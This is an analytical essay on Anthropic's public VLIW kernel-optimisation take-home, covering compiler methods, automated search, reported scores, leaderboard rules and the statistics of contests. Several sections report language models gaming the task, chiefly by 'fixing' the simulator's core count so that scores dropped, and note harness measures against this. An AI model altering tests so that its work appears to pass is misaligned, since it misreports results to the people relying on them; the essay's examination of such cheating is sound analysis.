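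The solver next changed the order of the list. The compiler had been receiving round 1 for every group, then round 2 for every group, and so on. The solver instead gave it all 16 rounds for the first group, then all 16 for the second, and so on. Groups now reached level 3 at different times, so their temporary results no longer piled up, and the program fitted into scratch memory and ran in 1,548 cycles. The solver calls this a fairly lucky coincidence, since nobody had designed the compiler to benefit from this order.

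Changes to the start of the program saved another 50 cycles, bringing the count to 1,498. Every constant had required a load, so the solver had the program calculate some constants from others, for example 16 as 4 × 4. The solver also loaded the root earlier so that the arithmetic could begin sooner.

The biggest saving, 258 cycles, came from using the 12 scalar units, which had been idle. Eight of them can do the work of one vector operation. The other four can do half of another, which the compiler finishes in the next cycle. This raised the chip's output from six vector operations per cycle to the equivalent of seven and a half. At best, that would have cut the total from 1,498 cycles to about 1,198. The actual result was 1,240.

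The last change addressed the end of the run, when only a few groups were still active and the bundles were partly empty. Listing the last four groups round by round gave the compiler more independent work to schedule and reduced the cycle count to 1,218. The solver chose four groups because that number gave the best result. The load units were still idle for about 80 cycles, but the solver expected returns from further compiler work to diminish quickly. The same compiler also produced working programs for smaller trees and fewer walkers, so it wasn't limited to the scored case.

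### Choosing operations and scheduling them

Compilers commonly choose instructions first and schedule them afterwards. Separating the two steps gives poor results on this task, and *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* uses a ratio to explain why. Each cycle has room for 7½ vector operations (counting the scalar units as one and a half vector units), 2 loads and 1 flow operation, so a program that uses the chip fully needs arithmetic, loads and selects in those proportions.

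Balancing the total work across the units is fairly easy. A programmer can replace lookups with selects to relieve the load units, then move some selects to the arithmetic units to relieve the flow unit. But the chip can't save an unused load from cycle 50 for use in cycle 600, so a program has to stay close to the ratio in nearly every cycle to approach 1,000 cycles. This is harder because the operations a group needs change as it moves down the tree, from no loads at the root to eight loads and no selects at level 8.

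So whether to replace a particular lookup depends on the schedule. If the load units are idle when a group reaches level 3, loading the nodes adds no time and the seven selects would be unnecessary. If they are busy, the selects may be faster. But each decision changes which units are busy later, and therefore the schedule it was based on. Scratch memory makes these decisions and the schedule even more interdependent. Spreading the groups out evens the load, but every group in progress needs space for its temporary results, and if the program keeps all 256 numbers and 256 positions in scratch memory, they already fill a third of its 1,536 words.

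The 1,158-cycle solution handles part of this with a better scheduler. It prioritizes operations that long chains of other operations depend on, and it gives groups separate temporary space so that one can select nodes while another is hashing. But the solution's author had already decided to use selection for levels 0 to 3, so the scheduler couldn't change that choice. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* describes the winner as whoever, or whatever system, finds the best point in a vast space of operations and schedules.

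### Why an exact score suits automated search

That description also explains why several groups have used the task to test automated search. *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) breaks this kind of search into four steps: look at earlier attempts, propose a new program, score it, and record what happened. A language model proposes the programs, and the loop runs until the results stop improving or the money runs out.

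A simulated cycle count is close to ideal for such a loop. The same program on the same data always gets the same count, whereas timings on a real machine vary from run to run, so a search that keeps the fastest of several hundred timings will keep some that were just lucky. The count also registers improvements as small as a few cycles, which the search can build on and a pass/fail test would miss. The program's answers can be checked without anyone reading the code.

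Scoring a program also takes little time. *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve* describes a small search with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, using free software that keeps a population of programs and uses a model to modify the better ones. Fifteen attempts cost $3 and took about half an hour, nearly all of it spent waiting for the model to respond. Ten of the fifteen programs failed outright, but the best ran in 2,160 cycles.

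Thirty more attempts over the next two hours improved this by only four cycles. The final count of 2,156 is just above the 2,048-cycle load limit, which suggests that the search never found selection, although the post doesn't say so. From a score, a model can learn that one program is slower than another, but not why. The post's author thinks this was the biggest limitation and suggests also giving the model the simulator's trace, a record of which units were busy in each cycle. Human entrants have had that trace from the start, and *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* relies on it at almost every step.

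Qu and colleagues offer some evidence that what happens between scored attempts matters. When they ran the same free search software with Claude Opus 4.6, only 12 of its 363 scored programs improved on the best so far. When they let the same model act as an agent that could choose which earlier attempts to study, run its own tests and keep notes, 24 of 56 programs improved on the best. Improvements usually become rarer as a program gets better, but that doesn't explain the plain search's lower rate, because it finished far behind the agent.

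An exact score also gives models an exact target for cheating, and Anthropic found that models had altered its tests. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the same task in *Harnessing Agentic Evolution*. They let their agents submit programs but prevented them from looking inside the scorer or writing an official score themselves. Qu and colleagues also hid the details of the scoring from their agents.

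### How well the task represents the job

*Anthropics Compiler Challenge* calls the task "an OK proxy" for a compiler engineer's work. That seems about right, because choosing instructions, scheduling them and fitting the results into limited space are central problems in real compilers. The chip is fictitious, but the post notes that VLIW designs are more common in AI hardware than many people realise. Hume says the trace viewer is similar to the tools Anthropic uses with Trainium, Amazon's AI chip.

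The same post lists several well-known compiler problems that the task avoids:

- The computation needs no branches or loops, so a compiler can lay out the entire run in advance.
- Every operation takes one cycle. On real chips a load from main memory usually takes far longer than an addition, and the schedule has to cover the wait.
- A program can almost ignore the danger of reading a memory location before or after another operation changes it. The 1,158-cycle solution moves loads and stores around freely because the tree and the results occupy separate parts of memory.
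- There are no caches, the small fast memories that make the cost of a load depend on what the program did earlier.

The task also omits numerical error. It uses whole numbers, so a solver can merge two stages of the hash without changing the answer. AI models mostly run on floating-point numbers, which the chip rounds, so regrouping a calculation can change the result slightly. An engineer then has to judge how much error is acceptable, and a cycle count can't measure that judgment.

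The public version also resembles the job less than the original test did. In Hume's first version, candidates had to find a bug before they could start, which tested whether they could build debugging tools. The public task involves little debugging and almost no system design or verification, which now make up much of the work of Anthropic's performance engineers. It is a good test of whether somebody can recognise that an apparent limit depends on an assumption, and then build tools to exploit that.

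*Anthropics Compiler Challenge* strongly favors the task without a time limit over the two-hour exam. It gives no reason, but the solutions suggest one. Reading the problem usually takes an hour, which leaves candidates one hour to write a scheduler, discover selection and balance the two. Most people would have to settle for the standard improvements, so the exam mainly measures how fast they can apply them. With unlimited time, an entrant can build a proper compiler and work on how selection and scheduling interact, which is the most interesting part of the problem and the closest to real compiler work. For an employer, the drawback is that a low count then also depends on how much free time or computing time the entrant could spend.

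## What outside solvers and later models achieved after the release

People began posting scores within hours of the release, and by the second day one solver had reportedly reached 1,000 cycles. But the lowest entries Anthropic received on the first day were invalid, and most of the other scores are known only from the solvers' own reports. Many solvers also don't say how much of the work a model did.

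### The invalid first-day entries

In every first-day entry below 1,300 cycles, a language model had changed the tests. Anthropic doesn't say how many such entries there were, but its notes describe one way this happens. The simulator contains code for a chip with several cores, although the public version deliberately sets the number of cores to one. A model finds this code and writes a program that splits the work among several cores. When the program runs no faster, the model treats this as a bug, traces it to the line that sets the number of cores, and "fixes" that line, which lowers the cycle count.

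If the work divided evenly, a second core would cut a 2,200-cycle program to 1,100 cycles, though the program itself would be no better. Each step looks like ordinary debugging, and 1,100 is a believable score, so an entrant who looked only at the final number could easily have submitted it without suspecting anything.

Anthropic's set-up may have made the mistake easier. The official tests are supposed to use a frozen copy of the simulator, so that changes to the working copy can't affect the score. On the afternoon of 21 January, Anthropic made a change to the test folder labelled "Make frozen problem not a symlink". Until then, the frozen copy was apparently a symlink, or pointer, to the working copy, so a model that changed the number of cores in one would have changed it in both. About half an hour after that change, Anthropic added its warning about cheating and the commands for checking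 an entry. One command lists changes to the test folder, but it would have missed an edit made through the symlink.

Another way to get a very low cycle count is to compute the answers before the program runs. *Anthropic's original take home assignment open sourced* (myahio, 2026), a discussion on the forum Hacker News, includes a claim of 41 cycles. The next day, the same person defended computing the answers in advance as the correct optimisation when the inputs are fixed. That is true for fixed inputs, but this task fixes only the sizes. The numbers in the tree are random, so a program that stores the answers for one tree gives wrong answers for the next.

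A sceptic in myahio's thread raised the same suspicion about Anthropic's own scores. Anthropic hasn't published Claude's programs, so outsiders can't rule out that the model loaded the answers. Somebody replied that such a program would have a far lower count than 1,487. That is a good argument against stored answers, but it doesn't rule out a trick like the extra cores, which produces plausible numbers. Hume watched one of the runs and describes the optimisations Claude made, and outsiders have since reported similar scores with other models. The reference scores are probably sound, but they too are self-reported.

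### What people reported in the first weeks

The most informative human score predates the release. A former applicant wrote in myahio's thread that they had spent a week of evenings on the test while interviewing and reached 1,112 cycles. They described the work as mostly manual and said they had done it before models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were available. No published solutions existed to copy. The applicant doesn't say which version of the test they took, so the count may not be comparable with Claude's.

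On the day of the release, another person in the thread reported 1,087 cycles, also by hand. Hume replied that this was "substantially better than Claude's" and suggested emailing it to Anthropic. His reply doesn't verify the score, because he was responding to a number in a comment and Anthropic had not yet published its warning. If the solver sent the program in that day, it must have been among the invalid entries. Otherwise it may be valid, but there is no public sign that anyone else has checked it.

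Several people reported even faster progress with models. One reached 1,137 cycles after an hour with Claude Opus. Another ran 20 agents in parallel and combined their ideas, going from 1,364 cycles to 1,121 and then 1,023 within the day. A third reported that GPT-5.2 reached 1,293 on its fifth attempt. All these claims were made on the day when every entry below 1,300 cycles that Anthropic received was invalid. They may still be true, since the people who made them may never have submitted anything, but they deserve little weight without the code.

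Tinygrad's score is easier to believe. Tinygrad is a compiler and software library from George Hotz's company, tiny corp, for running AI models on different chips. According to Baidya, Hotz posted in the week of the release that it had reached 1,340 cycles on the public leaderboard with a "fairly generic" backend, the part of a compiler that produces code for a particular chip. That beat Claude's best published score of 1,363. If Hotz's description is fair, a general tool needed only modest adaptation to beat a model that had worked on this problem for many hours. Hotz didn't say in the post whether a model helped write the backend.

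Hotz in turn offered an interview to anyone who beat 1,340 with a change good enough to add to tinygrad. Baidya describes this as a job offer, but the post he quotes mentions only an interview. The change had to be code that other engineers could maintain, so an unreadable program written only for this problem wouldn't qualify.

Other accounts show how hard the task was for people who started with less. *Optimizing Anthropic's VLIW SIMD Assignment* (2026) describes four days of work to reach 1,524 cycles, just short of Anthropic's threshold. The post is dated 22 January, a day after the release, so either the date or the four-day figure must be slightly wrong. *Optimizing a Kernel from 147,734 to 2,333 Cycles* (2026) is by somebody who had never optimised a kernel and didn't know what SIMD or VLIW meant. They got within 300 cycles of the 2,048-cycle minimum for programs that load every node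 from memory. People who fall short usually have less reason to write about it, so published scores probably make the task look easier than it is.

By February, beating Claude Opus 4.5 was no longer unusual. The solver who built a small compiler reached 1,218 cycles, and *Beating Claude at the Kernel Optimization Challenge* reports that a score of 1,158 ranked only 32nd on the leaderboard. At least 31 entrants therefore matched or beat that score, which was more than 200 cycles below Claude's best published result. The leaderboard doesn't show how many of them used Claude Opus 4.5 or a newer model.

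### One assisted win in detail

*Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge* explains unusually clearly who contributed what. Its author had little relevant experience and began by writing the code by hand, with advice from chatbots. Vector operations reduced the count to about 25,000 cycles. Pipelining, which lets one group of walkers start a stage while another group is in the next stage, later reduced it to about 2,700.

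At that point the author got stuck, and so did Claude Code when given the problem, the current program and a general instruction to improve it. The author then worked out how to avoid loads on the top three levels of the tree and improve the pipelining, and had Claude Code carry out large rewrites, which reached 1,514 cycles. Changing the batch size, which had been badly chosen, brought the final score to 1,474, just under the threshold of 1,487.

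Judging an assisted win requires knowing how the same model does without the person's ideas. Claude Code's failed attempt is a rough version of that comparison, and it suggests that the ideas mattered. But Claude Code had only a vague prompt, and the author suspected that Anthropic's set-up had a better prompt or feedback loop. A different model also got close without help. In January, a user in myahio's thread reached 1,526 cycles by giving GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, a one-line prompt. The author clearly did better than Claude Code alone, but perhaps not much better than the best available model could have done.

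### The leaderboard and its rules

The leaderboard began as a community project at a separate address and is now part of a puzzle collection on Paradigm's website, which preserves the old rankings. Paradigm also credits another board, run by a user called dougallj, with keeping the challenge going.

The judge's rules address most of the known ways to cheat. The judge counts the slowest of nine runs on fresh random data, so an entrant can't gain from storing answers or from a lucky set of inputs. It runs the entrant's Python only to produce a list of instructions for the chip. It then converts the list to plain data, removes anything that isn't a permitted kind of operation, and executes the rest on its own simulator. If a model has changed the number of cores on the entrant's computer, the official score isn't affected.

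Paradigm rejects programs that exploit the scoring software, but its published rules don't restrict the use of AI or require entrants to declare it. In January, someone at the firm announced the leaderboard in a post, which Baidya reproduces, and recommended the task as "a really great test for AI tool proficiency". A high position on the leaderboard is therefore good evidence that a program works, but it doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote it.

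Paradigm counted 650 players and 11,757 runs in August 2026, and 667 players and 14,165 runs by late November. At the average of about 21 runs per player, the 17 new players would account for only about 360 of the 2,408 new runs, so most probably came from people who were already taking part. The number of serious attempts is harder to estimate, because the board counts only people who submitted something, and entrants can submit up to ten times a day but test as often as they like on their own computers. Each entrant also needs an account on X, which one potential entrant complained about.

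According to a comment in myahio's thread, the leading score on 22 January was 1,000 cycles. It has probably improved since then, given several thousand further runs. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* describes a strategy from early February for getting below 1,000 cycles, but gives no finished program or score.

### From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5

Models working alone did badly in many of the first outside trials. One user in myahio's thread tested twelve combinations of model and setting, giving each the same instructions and a single attempt. GPT-5.2 did best, reaching 2,124 cycles in 16 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 took about an hour to reach 4,973 cycles, and four of the twelve combinations never improved on the starting program.

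These results were very sensitive to the set-up. Gemini 3 Pro was one of the four that made no progress, stopping after three minutes. Another user got it to 3,529 cycles with a few prompts over an hour, and in the small search with OpenEvolve it reached 2,160 in half an hour. GPT-5.2 got its good score at its ordinary setting, but at the highest reasoning setting it left the count at 147,734 after 34 minutes. More reasoning would not normally make a model that much worse, so something probably went wrong in that run. Each combination in the table was run only once, so the table doesn't show how often that happens.

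In March 2026, *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test* reported a much longer attempt with GPT-5.4. The author adapted instructions from Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, in which AI agents repeatedly change a program and measure the result. GPT-5.4 reached 1,523 cycles in about two hours and later 1,347, slightly better than Opus 4.5's best score. It then made no progress for an hour. The author gave the program to Claude Opus 4.6, which quickly reduced the count to 1,280 before it also stopped improving.

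The author wrote only about five short sentences and contributed no ideas about the program, so the result is close to a score for models alone. However, a person still had to tell GPT-5.4 to keep going when it stopped early, and decide when to switch models. The switch may have helped because Opus 4.6 was better at this task or because the new session started fresh. Running GPT-5.4 in a new session from the same point would have helped separate these explanations.

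The strongest model results come from the reference runs that Paradigm lists beside the human entries. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1,378 cycles in three hours, nearly matching what Opus 4.5 had achieved in many hours in Anthropic's improved harness. GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weights model, reached 1,990 cycles in three hours and 1,404 in 48 hours of iterative work. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, reached 999 cycles in four hours, 27% fewer than the best published score for Opus 4.5.

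These are single runs, and Paradigm doesn't give the prompts. They are still good evidence that models can find the deeper optimisations, because a program can't reach 999 cycles with the standard ones alone. Paradigm lists no runs by newer models such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so models may have been able to beat 999 by late 2026.

The table lists the main results in order. "Leaderboard" means that a judge outside the solver's control scored the program. This is the closest thing to verification in the public record, though the checks in January may have been weaker than today's.

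| Date | Cycles | Result | Who did the work | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 1,112 | Former applicant | Mostly a person | Self-reported; test version unknown |
| 21 January 2026 | Below 1,300 | All such entries Anthropic received | Models had altered the tests | Invalid |
| 21 January | 1,087 | Forum user | A person, by their account | Self-reported |
| 21 January | 1,023 | Forum user with 20 agents | AI-assisted | Self-reported |
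| 21 January | 1,293 | GPT-5.2, fifth attempt | Model alone | Self-reported |
| Late January | 1,340 | Tinygrad | Compiler; AI help not stated | Leaderboard |
| 22 January | 1,000 | First place | Not stated | Leaderboard, according to a forum user |
| Early February | 1,158 | 32nd place | Not stated | Leaderboard |
| 9 February | 1,218 | Small custom compiler | AI help not stated | Self-reported; method published |
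| 2026 | 1,474 | Blogger with chatbots and Claude Code | AI-assisted | Self-reported |
| March | 1,347 | GPT-5.4 | Model, with reminders to continue | Self-reported |
| March | 1,280 | Claude Opus 4.6, continuing from 1,347 | Models, with a person switching them | Self-reported |
| 2026 | 1,378 | Claude Opus 4.8, three hours | Model alone | Single run listed by Paradigm |
| 2026 | 999 | Claude Fable 5, four hours | Model alone | Single run listed by Paradigm |

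### Whether naming the target helps

Claude Opus 4.5 found the way past the memory limit only after Hume told it what cycle count was possible. A solver who has calculated that the loads alone take 2,048 cycles, and then learns that somebody has reached 1,487, knows that the calculation contains a false assumption, though not which one. It then makes sense to look for that assumption instead of making small improvements to the program.

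A published score can encourage people too. *Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge* is a first-person account by a solver who found the task incomprehensible at first and would normally have closed the page. The scores suggested that models could solve it, so it seemed worth trying with a chatbot's help.

Two users in myahio's thread reported good results from the prompt "beat 1487 cycles. go." GPT-5.2-Codex at its highest reasoning setting reached 1,606 cycles for one of them, in about 53 minutes, and 1,526 for the other. In the test of twelve combinations, the same model at the same setting had made no progress in 25 minutes. Taken at face value, these results suggest that naming a target number helped a great deal.

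But the successful run whose length is known also lasted about twice as long, and the rest of the instructions differed too. Two people using the same short prompt got scores 80 cycles apart, so the prompt doesn't explain all of the variation. People are also more likely to post about a surprisingly good run than a dull one. And the models in the other test could probably have found the target themselves, since Anthropic's notes in the same folder list every reference score. The short prompt may have helped mainly by telling the model not to stop at a worse score.

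Other attempts failed. The second user also tried Claude Opus 4.5, which stopped at 3,433 cycles. *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test* describes a March attempt in which GPT-5.4 got stuck at 1,347 cycles, even though it had been told not to stop until it got below 1,000.

Hume's observation is more convincing than the forum reports because he saw the same run before and after the hint. But he had no comparison run in which he told Claude to think again without giving a number, and Claude might have found the trick anyway. Measuring the effect would require running the same model many times for the same length of time, with the reference scores removed from the folder. Some runs would get the true target, some only encouragement, and some no hint. A group with an impossible target would also be useful, because a model that can't reach its target may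 be more likely to change the tests.

### Whether the best people are still ahead

The public evidence from January broadly fits Hume's claim that the best people were still ahead without a time limit. Claude's best published score was 1,363 cycles, while a former applicant claimed 1,112 with little help from models and tinygrad had 1,340 on the leaderboard. The 1,000-cycle result from the second day was even better, but a person using a model may have produced it.

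Fable 5 reached 999 cycles in four hours, beating every score in this record that a person claims to have reached mainly by hand. The former applicant needed a week of evenings. Hume's claim was about unlimited time, so four hours may not be a fair test of the model. GLM 5.2 cut its count by 29% when it had 48 hours instead of three and could work iteratively, and Fable 5 might also improve with more time.

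Anthropic's secret human record could still be lower than 999 cycles. The company says only that it is "substantially better" than Claude's scores from January. Hume used the same words about the reported 1,087, which is about 20% below Claude's best score, so Fable 5 may have since beaten the record. The published shortcuts still leave about 969 cycles of arithmetic, so unless someone used a cleverer method, a human record that still beats Fable 5 probably does so narrowly.

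Fable 5's score, unlike the early human scores, may have benefited from published solution methods. On 23 January, a participant in myahio's thread explained how to merge two stages of the hash and postpone one of its constants. By mid-February, a detailed account of the 1,218-cycle solution and a strategy for getting below 1,000 were public. Anthropic had asked people not to share solutions. *Optimizing a Kernel from 147,734 to 2,333 Cycles* acknowledges this request but shares one anyway. Its author considered the score too far from the hiring threshold to spoil anything. Fable 5 came out months later, so its training data may include some of this material. Paradigm doesn't say whether the model could search the web during its run.

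Even if Fable 5 had seen the tricks, it still had to combine them in a working program and schedule it almost perfectly. Opus 4.8 reached only 1,378, though it may have had access to much of the same material. But the applicant who reported 1,112 had to discover the methods, and Fable 5 may not have had to. Changing the hash, the tree and the mix of operations the chip can do in a cycle would give a better comparison, because both people and models would have to work out at least some of the shortcuts again.

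## What a winning entry proves, and what the lack of one does not

Anyone with a valid 1,400-cycle program for Anthropic's chip can prove that such a program exists by running it, no matter who wrote it, how long they took or how many other people failed. The entry also proves that somebody found the program, possibly with help. It doesn't prove that they could do it again, that a typical engineer could, or that the model would have failed with more time.

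The lack of a winning entry proves much less than a winning entry does. There may be no better solution, or nobody capable may have looked for one. For example, nobody seems to have publicly claimed a score below Claude Fable 5's 999 cycles that they reached mainly by hand. But Paradigm's leaderboard allows AI, so hardly anyone has a reason to try without it.

### How much a lack of winners proves

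Suppose each of *n* entrants has the same probability *p* of winning, and their attempts are independent. Each entrant fails with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that nobody wins is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If one entrant in 500 is good enough to win, a challenge with 500 entrants would still have a 0.998^500, or about 37%, chance of ending without a winner, even though the task is within human reach. It would take about 1,500 entrants to bring that chance down to 5%.

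An observer might start out thinking there is a 50% chance that one in 500 entrants can beat the model and a 50% chance that nobody can. After 500 failures, the observer should still give the first possibility about 27%. If only 50 of the 500 made a serious attempt, the figure is about 48%, so the challenge has provided almost no evidence.

The weakest assumption here is that entrants fail independently. According to Hume, most people who attempt Anthropic's task wrongly conclude that memory speed makes further progress impossible. If there is a 50% chance that every entrant shares a mistake like this, the chance that nobody wins is at least 50%, however many people enter.

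### Schneier's case against cracking contests

Cryptographers were arguing about this inference in the 1990s, when companies offered prizes to anyone who could break their encryption and presented the product as secure when nobody collected. Bruce Schneier (1998) argued in his security newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, that a contest without a winner "just means that no one won" and doesn't show that the product is secure.

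FEAL is an encryption algorithm from the 1980s. Its designers published an encrypted file and offered a prize to the first person who recovered the text. Nobody won, but cryptographers later broke FEAL repeatedly, using several methods.

Schneier thought most contests had unfair rules. A cryptographer normally knows the algorithm and can report any weakness, but many contests hid the algorithm and recognised only a complete break. He also noted that nobody controls the analysis, so ten people who work 100 hours each may all try the same things, or may not be competent. He thought the prizes were too small as well. At $125 an hour, which he called conservative, $10,000 covered two weeks of an expert's time, and the expert might not win. A reply on the cypherpunks mailing list, *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), added that a successful attacker may keep quiet and exploit the flaw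 once the product is on sale.

The complaint about unfair rules mostly doesn't apply to Anthropic's task, because the company published the whole simulator and the scoring script. Entrants know what they are working on and can check their own results. A cycle count also records partial progress. If nobody on a leaderboard reaches the target, everyone can still see whether the best entry is five cycles away or 500, whereas the FEAL contest gave no indication of how close anyone had come.

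Schneier's point about uncontrolled analysis still fully applies, because an exact score measures the program, not the effort spent finding it. His point about prizes applies too, since Anthropic offers no money. But he made an exception for the RSA challenges, public contests in tasks such as factoring large numbers, which he thought worked because researchers were already interested in the problems. Anthropic's task may be similar, since many job candidates kept working on it for fun after the time limit.

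Winners may also stay silent, though not for an attacker's reasons, since a fast program for an imaginary chip can't be used to steal anything. Anthropic takes entries by private email and doesn't promise to announce them, so a win might leave no public trace.

The sponsors of cracking contests hoped nobody would win, while Anthropic says people can win its challenge and wants to hire those who do. Schneier's criticism therefore applies to anyone who treats a long wait for a winner as proof that people have fallen behind AI models, not to the challenge itself.

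### Why the best entrant is a poor guide to the rest

The best result in a group tends to improve as the group grows, even if its members are no more able on average. For normally distributed scores, Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives a general formula. For the expected best of *n* scores it becomes

E(*n*) = *n* ∫ *x* Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) φ(*x*) d*x*.

Here *x* is a score in standard deviations above the mean, φ(*x*) measures how common that score is, and Φ(*x*) is the share of scores below it. A person comes first with score *x* if the other *n* − 1 people all score lower, and any of the *n* people could be the one who comes first. (Higher is better on this scale, the reverse of a cycle count.)

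Numerical integration gives 1.54 for the best of 10, 2.51 for the best of 100 and 3.24 for the best of 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the group adds less than the one before. Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives a simple upper bound of √(2 ln *n*), which also grows slowly.

Suppose 1,000 people compete with 10 runs of a model, and the average person is 1.5 standard deviations worse than the average run. If the average run scores zero, the expected score of the best run is 1.54 and that of the best person is 3.24 − 1.5 = 1.74. The best person would beat the best run in about 63% of such contests, even though a randomly chosen person would beat a randomly chosen run only about 14% of the time.

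The developer can easily overturn this result by running the model 16 times instead of 10. The expected best run then rises to 1.77, which puts the model slightly ahead even though neither the people nor the model has changed.

The calculation assumes that both groups have normally distributed scores with equal spread, and that all attempts are independent. Equal spread matters a great deal because, as Gwern explains, the expected gap between the best score and the mean is proportional to the standard deviation. If people vary twice as much as runs do, the best of 1,000 people is expected to score 6.48 of the runs' standard deviations above the human mean. That person could be expected to win even if the average person scored almost five of those standard deviations below the average run.

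Unlike a normal distribution, a cycle count also has a floor, and the best scores bunch together near it, so extra entrants help less than the formula predicts. Scores stop being independent once people publish solutions, because later entrants can start from the best earlier work. Model runs may not be independent either, and ten runs that all stop at the same false memory limit are worth little more than one.

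Chess is a real example of the effect of group size. According to *Why are (the best) women so good at chess* (2009), the 100 best German men are stronger players than the 100 best German women, but 96% of the gap is what one would expect from the much larger number of men who play. Knapp (2010) disputed that figure but still attributed about two thirds of the gap to the number of players.

Selecting only the highest human scores can bias a comparison between people and models. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) used a test that asks for ten words as different in meaning as possible. Several models beat the average of 100,000 people, but the top half, top quarter and top tenth of people each had a higher average than any model. The paper treats this as a persistent gap at the highest levels of creativity. However,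 it selected people by their scores but averaged all 500 responses from each model. If scores are normally distributed, selecting the top half is enough on its own to raise a group's average by about 0.8 standard deviations. A fairer test would have compared the top half of people with the top half of each model's responses.

### Unequal effort

Anthropic gives people unlimited time, while Claude Opus 4.5 worked for 11.5 hours to reach 1487 cycles. If 1,000 people each spend ten hours on the task, they spend 10,000 hours in total, compared with 115 hours for ten model runs of 11.5 hours each. A human win under these conditions still counts, but it doesn't show whether people or the model would do better with the same total hours.

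Total effort doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to the number of entrants. *Incentives and problem uncertainty in innovation contests*, an analysis of software contests, found that more rivals make each competitor try less hard but make it more likely that someone finds an exceptional solution. For the most uncertain problems, that gain outweighed the loss of effort. Rivals probably discourage people less in Anthropic's challenge, where anyone who scores below 1487 can write in, than on a leaderboard with a single first place.

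Neither Anthropic nor Paradigm reports what the computation for its model runs cost. *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve* reports a cost of $9 for the full search, which would pay an expert for about four minutes at Schneier's 1998 rate. The search got stuck above 2,100 cycles, much worse than a good human solution, but the example shows that a contest with equal budgets would be very different from one with equal hours.

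The score to beat can also change, as it did when a better harness improved Claude Opus 4.5's result from 1487 cycles to 1363. Anyone who claims to have beaten a model therefore needs to state the harness, the running time and the date as well as the model.

People's scores also depend on the conditions. *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI* repeated an experiment in which people and chatbots think of unusual uses for everyday objects. The researchers thought the original instructions and time limit had put people at a disadvantage, so they also ran a version with both changed. The chatbots still did better on average, but their lead was no longer statistically significant when only each participant's best idea counted. Because the researchers changed the time limit and instructions together, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

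For human baselines in chemical and biological tests, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them and what resources they could use. An open challenge can't provide most of this. A developer could ask entrants about their experience, their hours and the models they used, and publish the number of entries, but it still wouldn't know how many people had tried and given up without entering.

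### What an AI-assisted win measures

An AI-assisted win is evidence of what the person added only when compared with the same model working alone. If the model's own solution takes *M* cycles and the solution it produces with the person takes *A*, the person's contribution is *M* − *A* cycles. The model needs the same tools, starting code and amount of computation in both cases, and both need repeating because results vary.

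Open challenges rarely supply *M*, and the answer can depend on which substitute is used. *Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge* describes how a blogger reached 1,474 cycles using chatbots and Claude Code. The table compares that one entry with four model results.

| Model result used as *M* | Cycles | Apparent contribution of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, stuck on the blogger's own program | about 2,700 | about 1,226 cycles |
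| GPT-5.2-Codex with a one-line prompt | 1,526 | 52 cycles |
| Claude Opus 4.5, best score at launch | 1,487 | 13 cycles |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in the improved harness | 1,363 | −111 cycles |

The top row comes closest to the right comparison because the tool and the starting program were the same. But 1,226 is probably too high, because Claude Code's prompt was vague. The bottom row shows that a model with a better harness and many hours can do better than the blogger did with ordinary tools, not that the blogger made the program worse.

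The post also says that the chatbots suggested changes that would speed up a real processor but not the simulated one, and that they made more mistakes as the program improved, so the author had to keep questioning them. The author's last correction, to the batch size, saved only 40 cycles, but the entry would have missed the threshold without it.

Some human contributions require no skill and could be made by a short script. Someone who runs a model 20 times and submits the best result can expect to gain almost 1.9 standard deviations over an average run, if the scores are independent and normally distributed. To separate judgment from persistence, the control should give the model as many attempts as the person made and automatically tell it to continue whenever it stops early.

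Even a carefully measured contribution applies only to one person working with one model. A stronger model may not need to be told what the person had to point out, which would shrink the contribution. Or it may be better at carrying out an expert's ideas, in which case *A* could fall faster than *M* and the expert would add more.

### Who enters, and whom a paid study would miss

A winning entry proves that a better solution exists even if entrants are self-selected, but self-selection affects what a lack of winners shows. Suppose 20 of 10,000 engineers could beat the model, and about 500 of the 10,000 enter. If the able engineers are as likely to enter as everyone else (5%), the chance that none of them enters is 0.95^20, or 36%. That chance falls to 12% if they are twice as likely to enter, and rises to 60% if they are half as likely, perhaps because they are busy with well-paid work.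 The number of entrants is practically the same in all three cases.

Franke, Reinsberger and Topic studied who enters crowdsourcing contests. They combined data from a real contest with a survey and archival records, so they could also study people who had chosen not to enter. Strong problem-solvers were more likely to take part, as organisers hope, but the effect was much weaker than earlier research had assumed, and some people who could have supplied excellent solutions did not enter.

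Open calls can still find people an organisation would never have thought to ask. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 scientific problems that 26 firms had posted on InnoCentive, a website that offers cash prizes for solutions. The firms' own scientists had failed to solve most of the problems, in some cases after years of work. Outsiders solved 49 of the 166, or 29.5%.

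People on InnoCentive were more likely to win if they considered the problem further from their own field, which Jeppesen and Lakhani attribute to the different methods these solvers brought. Women also did better than men, and they suggest that women's position outside the scientific establishment may be part of the reason. They corrected these results for self-selection by using InnoCentive's record of who had opened each problem to estimate who among them would submit a solution. Anthropic's public code doesn't come with a comparable list of people who read the task and decided not to enter.

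InnoCentive's records also allow a rough check of the formula for the chance that a contest has no winner. The 166 problems attracted about 1,640 entries, of which 75, or about 4.6%, won. If each problem had received ten entries, all with an equal chance of winning, about 63% of the problems should have remained unsolved, but about 70% did. Equal chances are clearly too simple an assumption, and entries weren't evenly spread. Solved problems received 16.8 on average and unsolved ones 7.0. More entries probably helped, but harder problems may also have put people off.

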